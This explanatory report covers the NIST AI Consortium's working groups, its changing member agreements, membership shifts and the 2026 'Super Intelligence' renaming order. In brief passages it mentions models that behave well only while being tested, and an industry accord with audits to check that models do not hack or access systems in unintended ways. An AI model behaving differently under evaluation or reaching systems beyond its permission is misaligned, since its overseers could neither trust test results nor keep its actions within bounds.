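NIST is restarting this group from the old consortium, which implies that it had stopped, though NIST has not said when or why. The group is meant to share what its members learn about new ways to measure and evaluate AI for chemical and biological security. NIST has not promised a draft standard, template or tool kit from it, and it seems to be mainly a place for specialists to compare methods.

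The specialists have a particular need for one because they can't measure uplift by letting anyone attempt the dangerous task itself. They rely on substitutes, such as DualChem's questions or harmless exercises, and argue about how well these represent the real danger. ARIA has the same difficulty with its television spoilers, but a poor substitute does less harm there. If the specialists' evaluators overestimate the danger, developers may block legitimate medical research, and if the evaluators underestimate it, the consequences could be very serious.

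The results would mainly help the government institute that tests models for such abilities, and the developers and outside organizations that run their own tests. The March 2026 slides list SecureBio and the research organization RAND among the institute's partners.

The group had published nothing under its own name by December 2026. In November, NIST released draft practices for measuring uplift, a closely related problem, but presented them as its own work. Members of the group may have contributed to those practices, and to the misuse guidelines of January 2025, without public credit.

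### Harms and adoption

Only the chemical and biological security group deals purely with harm. Finding a better way to recognize a dangerous model does not in itself lead more people to use AI.

Of the six groups, the documentation group comes closest to working purely on AI adoption. NIST justifies its templates mostly by saying they will save companies time, and developers can leave many of the fields about harm blank. A carefully completed template can still deter a buyer, which is one reason to make the risk fields compulsory.

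Three groups consider both harm and usefulness. The TEVV draft is meant to help organizations check for injuries and misuse as well as for speed and quality. ARIA's annotators record whether an application was useful and whether it broke its rules. BENGAL's members study faults in language models so that analysts can use the models with more confidence, which treats harm as an obstacle to adoption. That is a legitimate way to work on safety if someone is prepared to tell the analysts not to use a model whose faults can't be fixed.

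The AI Action Plan also asks NIST to measure how much AI raises productivity, and the methods group could reasonably make that its first priority. It could just as reasonably start with models that behave well only while someone is testing them.

All five of the 2024 groups dealt with risks, so the six current groups give more weight to adoption. Two of the earlier subjects, synthetic content and red-teaming, no longer have their own group. Red-teaming continues within ARIA as one of its three levels of testing. Synthetic content does not clearly fit any of the six groups, although NIST restored it to the consortium's focus areas in May 2026.

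## How the members' agreement changed from 2023 to 2026

NIST wrote the consortium's changes of direction into the CRADA, the contract members sign. It drafted the first version in December 2023, issued a revised one in March 2025, and sent existing members an amendment after the renaming in 2026. NIST offers the current template only to qualifying applicants, so outsiders know the newest terms mainly from its notices and FAQs.

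### The agreement of December 2023

Membership cost $1,000 a year. If all 280 or so members had paid, NIST would have collected about $280,000, less than 3% of the institute's $10 million budget.

Members could argue for particular working groups, but NIST had the final say. It could therefore presumably have replaced the five groups of 2024 with the six of 2026 without changing the members' agreement.

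Members agreed to publish results jointly and to put inventions from the shared work in the public domain. The second term is unusual because a company that signs a CRADA can normally get an option on an exclusive license to inventions that government staff make in the joint research. That option is often the company's main reason for signing. Consortium members gave it up, but in return none of them had to worry that a rival would patent a testing method they had all worked on. The arrangement suits measurement because a test is most useful when everyone can run it, but it also gave companies a reason to keep their most valuable ideas out of the discussions.

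The agreement excluded national security testing of models, which the institute did. Consortium members did study how to evaluate chemical and biological misuse, so the agreement presumably let them develop methods together but not apply them to a particular company's model.

The term that mattered most later let NIST end an organization's membership if it didn't sign an amendment, whereas a party to a contract can normally refuse a change and keep the original terms. NIST doesn't pay members, so a removed organization would lose no money, but it would lose its access to the other members and its chance to influence NIST's methods.

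### The revision of March 2025

In March 2025 the technology magazine WIRED reported that NIST had revised the agreement, removing "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and asking them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". Two weeks later, *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) recounted these findings and added that the previous agreement had encouraged researchers to look for bias and discrimination in models' output.

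Much of the new wording came from President Trump's executive order of January 2025. The order calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and lists human flourishing and economic competitiveness among the aims of American AI policy. NIST added the order's language to the members' research contract within about two months.

In *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, Whitford (2025) saw the directive as a test for NIST, which had long guarded its reputation for staying out of politics. But she noted that the agency had faced such tensions before.

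#### Whether fairness is ideological

Smith, who directs a responsible AI program at the University of California, Berkeley, made the fullest argument against the revision. Using two examples from her own research, she argued that unfairness in AI is a measurable fault and that calling its study ideological is itself a political position.

In the first, she and her colleagues wrote to ChatGPT in ten varieties of English, including African American and Indian English. Its replies to the other varieties showed 9% less comprehension than its replies to standard American and British English, and were 25% worse for demeaning content, 15% worse for condescension and 19% worse for stereotyping. Someone who has to use a chatbot to claim a public benefit could get poorer service because of how they write.

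In the second example, image generators exaggerated a real gender imbalance. When the researchers asked for pictures of financial analysts, only 16% of the images included women, although women hold 43.9% of those jobs in the United States.

The comprehension result is harder to dismiss as politics. A system that misunderstands some users works badly for them, and a company that wants more customers has as much reason to fix it as a civil rights group does. Smith also pointed out that fewer women than men say they trust generative AI, and that this lowers adoption. By that argument, NIST was cutting a subject that could have helped the administration achieve its own goal.

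In the image result, counting the women is simple, but choosing the number to compare the count with involves values. A developer could aim for 44%, to match the workforce, or for 50%, to avoid suggesting that the job belongs to men. The administration might reasonably call the second choice a social agenda. But it could object only because someone had measured the images, so the objection is a reason to state the target openly, not to drop the research.

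"Ideological bias" has the same difficulty. A tester could run a sound experiment to check whether a model refuses to write jokes about one party's politicians but not the other's. In other cases, people disagree about what a neutral answer would be, so the tester has to pick a standard before measuring. In the wording that WIRED reported, NIST asked members to reduce this bias but did not define it, which is odd for a measurement agency.

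Smith warned of the harm from "suppressing discourse or research on AI fairness". NIST stopped asking for expertise in AI fairness, but members could still study it on their own. The consortium also continued its technical work after the revision, holding its workshop on monitoring AI systems that May.

The three deleted terms were still missing from the expertise NIST asked for in October 2026. NIST also no longer uses the added phrase, "ideological bias", to attract members. The phrase does not appear in its press release on the renaming, its July FAQs or its current application page, though NIST may have kept it in the contract itself.

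### Joining under the 2026 rules

In 2023, as NIST (2023) explained in the founding notice, the agency planned to stop taking letters of interest once it had chosen the participants. It now takes them continuously. An organization joins in four steps:

1. It sends NIST a letter of interest by web form, email or post, setting out the role it wants, the expertise it offers, and the products, data or other capabilities it would use. NIST estimates that this takes about five minutes. The letter should contain no trade secrets, because NIST will not treat anything in it as proprietary.
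2. NIST screens the organization under internal procedures that it has not published.
3. NIST selects from the complete letters in the order they arrived.
4. The organization signs the CRADA and names in it every person who will take part.

NIST encourages foreign organizations to apply, but an independent researcher needs an employer or some other legal entity to do so.

Selecting members in the order their letters arrive is simple and makes favoritism harder, but it doesn't ensure a balanced membership. If NIST had room for 20 new members and the first 20 suitable letters came from software companies, a hospital that applied the next day would have to wait, even if the consortium needed someone who had used AI on patients. Large companies are more likely to apply early because they have staff who read the Federal Register every morning. The order matters only if membership is limited, and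 NIST has not announced a limit.

The rule on naming people applies to anyone who helps with the research, including temporary helpers and people who never deal with NIST or another member. If a university's team wants a graduate student to clean up a dataset for a task group, the student can't start until NIST has amended the university's contract and returned the signed copy. NIST gives no reason for the rule, but it probably wants to know who has access to sensitive material and whose inventions the agreement covers. The rule mainly burdens universities and start-ups, where people join and leave often.

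It is unclear whether members still have to pay the $1,000 fee. PolicyRisk wrote in its digest of the 2026 notice that there was "no cost to join", but it may have meant only that applying is free. NIST does not mention a fee in its FAQs or on the application page.

### What existing members have to sign

In the Federal Register notice of 29 May 2026, NIST wrote that existing members "may be asked" to sign amendments reflecting the consortium's new direction, but in a press release the same day it wrote that they "must sign" them. By the end of July, NIST had sent draft amendments to every original member with an active agreement.

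The reference to active agreements suggests that some had already lapsed. Members whose agreements were still active needed a signature from someone with the authority to bind the organization, often a lawyer or an executive who had never attended a meeting. NIST told members not to sign a draft that named the wrong principal investigator, the person who leads an organization's part of the research. A member that had changed its name had to explain why and say whether a merger was involved. Some members may have dropped out because, after two and a half years, nobody there still felt responsible for the paperwork.

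#### National security research

The separate national security research groups in the 2026 notice seem to conflict with the 2023 agreement, which kept national security testing out of the consortium.

"Research" is a broader word than "testing", so the new provision may not fully reverse the old exclusion. For example, NIST could have a separate group develop a method for measuring how well models find flaws in military software, and leave the institute to use it to test actual models. Members are signing before they know the terms for joining this work. Participation is optional, so the risk to them is small, but a university that doesn't allow classified research on campus might want to know how close the consortium will come to doing any.

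### What members may say in public

Under the 2023 agreement, members could use set wording to describe their role without asking NIST for further approval.

NIST said in July that the amended agreement "limits what members can say publicly about the Consortium" to the set text of three sentences. These describe the member's role, give a disclaimer about commercial products, and refer to the two Federal Register notices. NIST added that members should make no further public statements and that it would "take appropriate action" if they did, but did not say what that action would be.

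Members may also share information about the consortium on social media if it comes from NIST. A member could repost NIST's press release announcing the new name, but apparently not FedScoop's article about it. A member that plans to publish something longer, such as an opinion article, should send NIST the draft, and the consortium's staff will arrange for the agency's press office "to review and clear the request".

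NIST gives no reason for these limits, but they are probably meant partly to keep members from implying a government endorsement. A start-up that sells a hiring program could put "NIST AI Consortium member" on its website and let customers assume that the government had tested the product. The consortium has too many members for NIST to check every advertisement, and a fixed statement with a disclaimer solves the problem with little effort. NIST also has reason to be cautious because some discussions are sensitive, such as those about chemical weapons.

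NIST could address both concerns without approving opinion articles in advance. It could ban members from advertising their membership or revealing confidential discussions, while leaving them free to say that a task group has the wrong priorities.

#### Policy organizations

The rule on opinion articles is also vague, because NIST refers to an "external piece" without specifying its subject. The rule could require a member to clear only what it writes about the consortium, or anything it publishes on AI.

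The difference is large for members that publish on AI policy as a central part of their work. Such members on NIST's current list include the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Future of Life Institute, the Federation of American Scientists and the Center for a New American Security. Under the broad reading, a government press office would review their criticism of the government.

The narrow reading, that the rule covers only statements about the consortium, is much more likely. The preceding answers in the FAQs concern such statements, and it is hard to imagine these organizations, or Microsoft and Google, agreeing to anything wider. Members have also kept commenting on NIST itself, which the narrow reading would allow, as the Federation of American Scientists did to the Associated Press in November 2026.

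Even the narrow rule can discourage members from publishing criticism. Suppose a policy group's researcher spends six months on the list of open problems in AI evaluation and concludes that the large developers kept the hardest problem off it. She can raise this inside the task group, but if she writes an article about it, the agency that runs the group will see it first and can presumably refuse to clear it. She may decide to write about something else. A cautious employer might tell her to avoid the whole subject because nobody has explained what the rule covers.

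The rule also limits what the public can learn about the consortium. Much of what outsiders know about its first year came from members such as the University of Maryland and BABL AI, whose accounts would go beyond the statement members are permitted to make today. NIST could make up for this by publishing more itself, but it has not started publishing meeting records.

### The August restart

NIST does not appear to have announced that the consortium's activities resumed in August 2026 as planned. However, it updated both the application page and the membership list on 20 October, which suggests it was still processing members.

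The lack of news is weaker evidence of inactivity than it would have been in 2024, because if a task group met in September, its members could not announce it on their own.

An August start also faced practical obstacles. At the end of July some members were still asking for corrections to their amendments, and NIST was putting off most changes to project teams until it had finished the current round. A member whose researchers had left since 2024 could not send replacements until then. NIST had also promised to begin its first review of new applicants within 60 days of the May notice, by 28 July, but in FAQs published on 29 July it still wrote that the review "will begin". A partial restart in August, with the members who had already signed, seems more plausible than a full one.

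### Who is still a member

The membership list that NIST updated in October 2026 has 190 names, though the true number is slightly lower because Duquesne University and two campuses of the State University of New York each appear twice. A NIST slide from March 2026 gave the total as more than 290, so the consortium appears to have lost about a third of its members while NIST was inviting new ones. One entry on the October list, "Kaiser Foundation Health Plan (KPMG LLP)", seems to combine a health insurer and an accounting firm.

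The table compares the October list with the February 2024 founding list (NIST, 2024) for some of the better-known founding members.

| Kind of organization | Still listed | No longer listed |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and research institutes | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft | Allen Institute for AI |
| Chipmakers | NVIDIA | AMD |
| Banks and card companies | Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard | Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Visa |
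| Consulting and auditing | Deloitte, Ernst & Young, PwC | Accenture, BABL AI |
| Civil rights, privacy and labor | National Fair Housing Alliance | UnidosUS, Electronic Privacy Information Center, AFL-CIO Technology Institute |
| AI safety and biosecurity | METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research, FAR AI, Center for AI Safety | SecureBio |
| State governments | Kansas | California |

Visa and AMD also left, though they have no obvious reason to object to a consortium that promotes American AI. Most of the specialist AI safety groups have stayed, as have Black in AI and Queer in AI, which would have had more reason than most to dislike the deletion of "AI fairness". Still, the consortium has lost its only representative of organized labor and two of its best-known civil rights and privacy groups, so fewer members are likely to raise the subjects that NIST stopped asking about.

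SecureBio's absence is the most surprising, because NIST has restarted the group on chemical and biological security. NIST still counted SecureBio among the institute's partners in March 2026, so SecureBio may prefer to work with the government through that partnership.

NIST has not explained when or why any name disappeared. Some of the missing organizations may have refused the amendment, and others may have closed, merged, let their agreements lapse, or still been correcting their paperwork in October. No organization seems to have said publicly that it declined to sign. This suggests that few left in protest, because the amendment's limits on speech would not apply to an organization that rejected it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, for example, campaigns publicly and would probably have announced it if it had left in protest.

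New members are harder to identify. The most likely is Elon Musk's xAI, which appears on the October list as SpaceXAI. The company stayed out of the government's AI safety work in 2024, so it probably joined through the 2026 invitation. The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience also joined after the founding list, but it may have been among the members NIST added in the spring of 2024.

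## The switch to "super intelligence" in autumn 2026

On 29 September 2026, four months after NIST renamed the consortium, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The order directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI".

The order applies to official letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. It does not change statutes or existing regulations, contracts and grants, according to the law firm Wiley in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). It also keeps the legal definition of AI from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, so "Super Intelligence" covers any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives people have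 set.

The definition could still change. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the statutory one, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). That deadline passed on 28 November, apparently without a public draft. Wiley expects the proposal to affect the laws that authorize NIST's work on AI standards, so a change that is now only in vocabulary could later alter NIST's legal duties.

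### The reasons given

Trump's main complaint was that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He tried out the new name at the United Nations a week before the order and then asked his followers on Truth Social to vote. Of more than 50,000 votes, 65% went to "super intelligence". Stanciuc reports that the only other option was "superior intelligence", so voters could not choose to keep the existing name. In a YouGov poll that included "artificial intelligence", 53% of respondents preferred it and 9% preferred "super intelligence" (Lawler, 2026, *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*).

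The better argument, in the order, is that today's leading systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". Lawler also saw a commercial motive. Leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley fear that public hostility to AI and data centers will hold the industry back, and a new label might help them change the subject. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has begun calling data centers "superintelligence factories".

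### What NIST changed

NIST had retitled its AI topic page "Super intelligence" by the next afternoon. It added a note that the agency "is working to update its communications". NASA uses almost the same sentence.

The change is incomplete. The topic page's menu still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name, and two NIST research centers on the page still have "AI" in their titles. On its computer security site, NIST warns that many of its earlier publications use the older term. The topic page also offers resources for "trustworthy and responsible super intelligence technologies", which looks odd because NIST removed both adjectives from the consortium's purpose in May.

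NIST updated the consortium's application page on 20 October. NIST now seeks "a measurement science for super intelligence" and expertise in "Super Intelligence Metrology", but the update looks hasty. NIST left in a question about applicants' "AI expertise" and a statement that the first review of applications "will begin in June 2026". The statement of purpose still follows the AI Action Plan's wording instead of the May notice's, probably because NIST created the page before it wrote the notice.

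The consortium itself has kept its name. The application page still uses "NIST AI Consortium", and NIST does not appear to have announced another name. The most likely reason is that the name is in the Federal Register and in contracts that members were signing over the summer, and the order exempts both.

The institute, by contrast, is now on its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its mission sentence barely changed. Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, a partner page that keeps the earlier wording, says the center helps secure "commercial AI systems", where NIST now writes "commercial SI systems". NIST probably moved "innovation" ahead of "standards" in the title to keep an abbreviation people already knew, rather than to signal a change in priorities, since a literal replacement would have produced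 "CSISI".

### Two meanings of one term

Researchers were using "superintelligence" long before the order, usually for something that does not yet exist. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes a typical definition from Guy Zidkia, who runs the company mylo AI: intelligence that "surpasses the best human minds across virtually every field". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had this sense in mind when he doubted that people could keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are.

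The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has adopted the administration's spelling but gives the term a third meaning. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond applies it to persistent, goal-directed agents that outperform human experts in several respects. He contrasts it with "artificial intelligence", which he calls an umbrella term that also covers chess engines and spam filters, whereas the order makes "Super Intelligence" the umbrella term.

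| System | Researchers' usual meaning | Hammond's meaning | The order's meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | No | No | Yes |
| Program that reads medical scans | No | No | Yes |
| Persistent agent that beats experts in several fields | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agent that surpasses the best people in nearly every field | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The difference matters most when someone proposes a rule. In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. He meant a possible future technology, but under the order's definition, a ban on superintelligence would cover software such as spam filters.

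The technology industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word, while the order writes "Super Intelligence" as two capitalized words. The spelling is supposed to distinguish the two meanings, but NIST often writes "super intelligence" in lower case, and the terms sound the same when spoken.

### Standards and tests

A technical standard has to state which systems it covers. Suppose a hospital's contract requires its supplier to test "any super intelligence" in a product by a certain method. The supplier of a program that reads scans could argue in good faith that its product is not a super intelligence. The hospital wins that argument easily if the contract cites the statutory definition. Otherwise, the two sides may end up paying lawyers to settle whether the requirement covers the program, which the term "AI" would have made clear.

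The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, found a simple remedy in its notice to grant applicants, *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The notice prints the statutory definition in full, with "[Super]" where the law has "Artificial". NIST could do the same in every document it issues, which would add a paragraph to each.

That would not help when documents from different bodies have to work together. Wiley warned of trouble if federal terms diverge from those in international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programs, and Dickey's *AI by any other name?* raised a similar concern about companies' AI governance programs. For example, the consortium's draft standard for testing will go to committees that work on "artificial intelligence", so if NIST writes the next draft in the new vocabulary, someone will have to translate it back.

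Test results are even easier to misread. NIST's November draft on "SI-Driven Uplift" also covers models that are far from superhuman. A reader who knows only the older meaning of "super intelligence" might think that NIST was studying machines beyond human ability, or that a government laboratory had certified that such machines exist.

The switch also leaves measurement scientists without a distinct word for a model that surpasses the best experts in almost every field. If a test one day identified such a model, "superintelligence" would be the natural name for it, but the word would already be in use for all the models that had not reached that level.

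The consortium's most immediate risk is that the wrong organizations will apply. "Super Intelligence Metrology" could mean measuring how far a system exceeds human ability, or measuring any AI. A farm equipment maker whose cameras tell weeds from crops might reasonably conclude that NIST doesn't want it as a member, even though agriculture is one of the consortium's focus areas.

### Objections and replies

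Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. That objection is weaker than it would have been a few years ago. Hammond points out that the best models now make mathematical discoveries worthy of a Fields Medal in an afternoon, so "super" fairly describes what they can do in some fields. The better objection is that the order applies the term too broadly, because the achievements of a few systems don't justify using it for all the others.

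On 1 December, Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, guaranteed that from the following year Congress would use "SI" only for a leading language model that had reached or was close to "the high bar of super intelligence". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had already ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", so a company that sells to both the state and federal governments may need two sets of paperwork.

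Trump has mostly responded by insisting on the new term. He called people who still use the old one "the enemy", and on 4 December he said the new one was "much more accurate". He added that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". Neither he nor the White House seems to have answered the objection that the new term already meant something else.

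Agencies have mostly complied, some more thoroughly than others. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes a cable that extends the change to emails, speeches and job titles but exempts legal language and historical records. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) reports that NASA employees raised concerns as senior officials pressed them to hurry. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects from its science office had "AI" in their names.

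### Compared with the renaming in May

In May NIST gave the consortium a new purpose, focus areas and task groups, invited new members and asked existing ones to sign amended contracts. It did none of this in the autumn. Because the order adopts the existing legal definition, a project that fitted the consortium's scope on 28 September still fitted it on 30 September.

Removing "safe and trustworthy" from the consortium's purpose took away a condition that the AI had to meet, whereas replacing "AI" with "super intelligence" removed no requirement. The new wording would still startle a reader who didn't know about the order. NIST now invites organizations to help "promote the development of super intelligence", which in the researchers' sense would mean helping to build machines that outdo humanity.

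It is unclear whether NIST also cut AI safety, fairness and other fields from its list of expertise when it changed the vocabulary. If it did, the update went beyond replacing a word, and NIST did not announce the cuts to applicants.

Because the order exempts existing contracts, the public statement prescribed for members still refers to "AI". They will presumably keep using that term until NIST sends them another amendment.

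### The accord signed the same day

Also on 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is separate from the order (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

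The companies agreed to maintain internal controls that keep their technology behaving as intended. They also agreed to have outside auditors check those controls and check that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". These concerns apply to the most advanced models, so the accord in practice uses "Super Intelligence" more narrowly than the order Trump signed that day.

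Trump called the agreement "morally binding". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no penalty for breaking it, and reported that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. An auditor who depends on a company for repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and outsiders would struggle to detect this if the findings were private.

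On 3 December the White House said that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Reuters also reported that minimum standards for the internal controls were due on 31 January 2027.

No published account of the accord appears to describe a role for the consortium. All six companies are on the consortium's October membership list, and auditors will need the kind of agreed testing methods that the consortium exists to develop. But NIST has yet to publish a full draft of its testing standard, so the auditors will probably start work without one.
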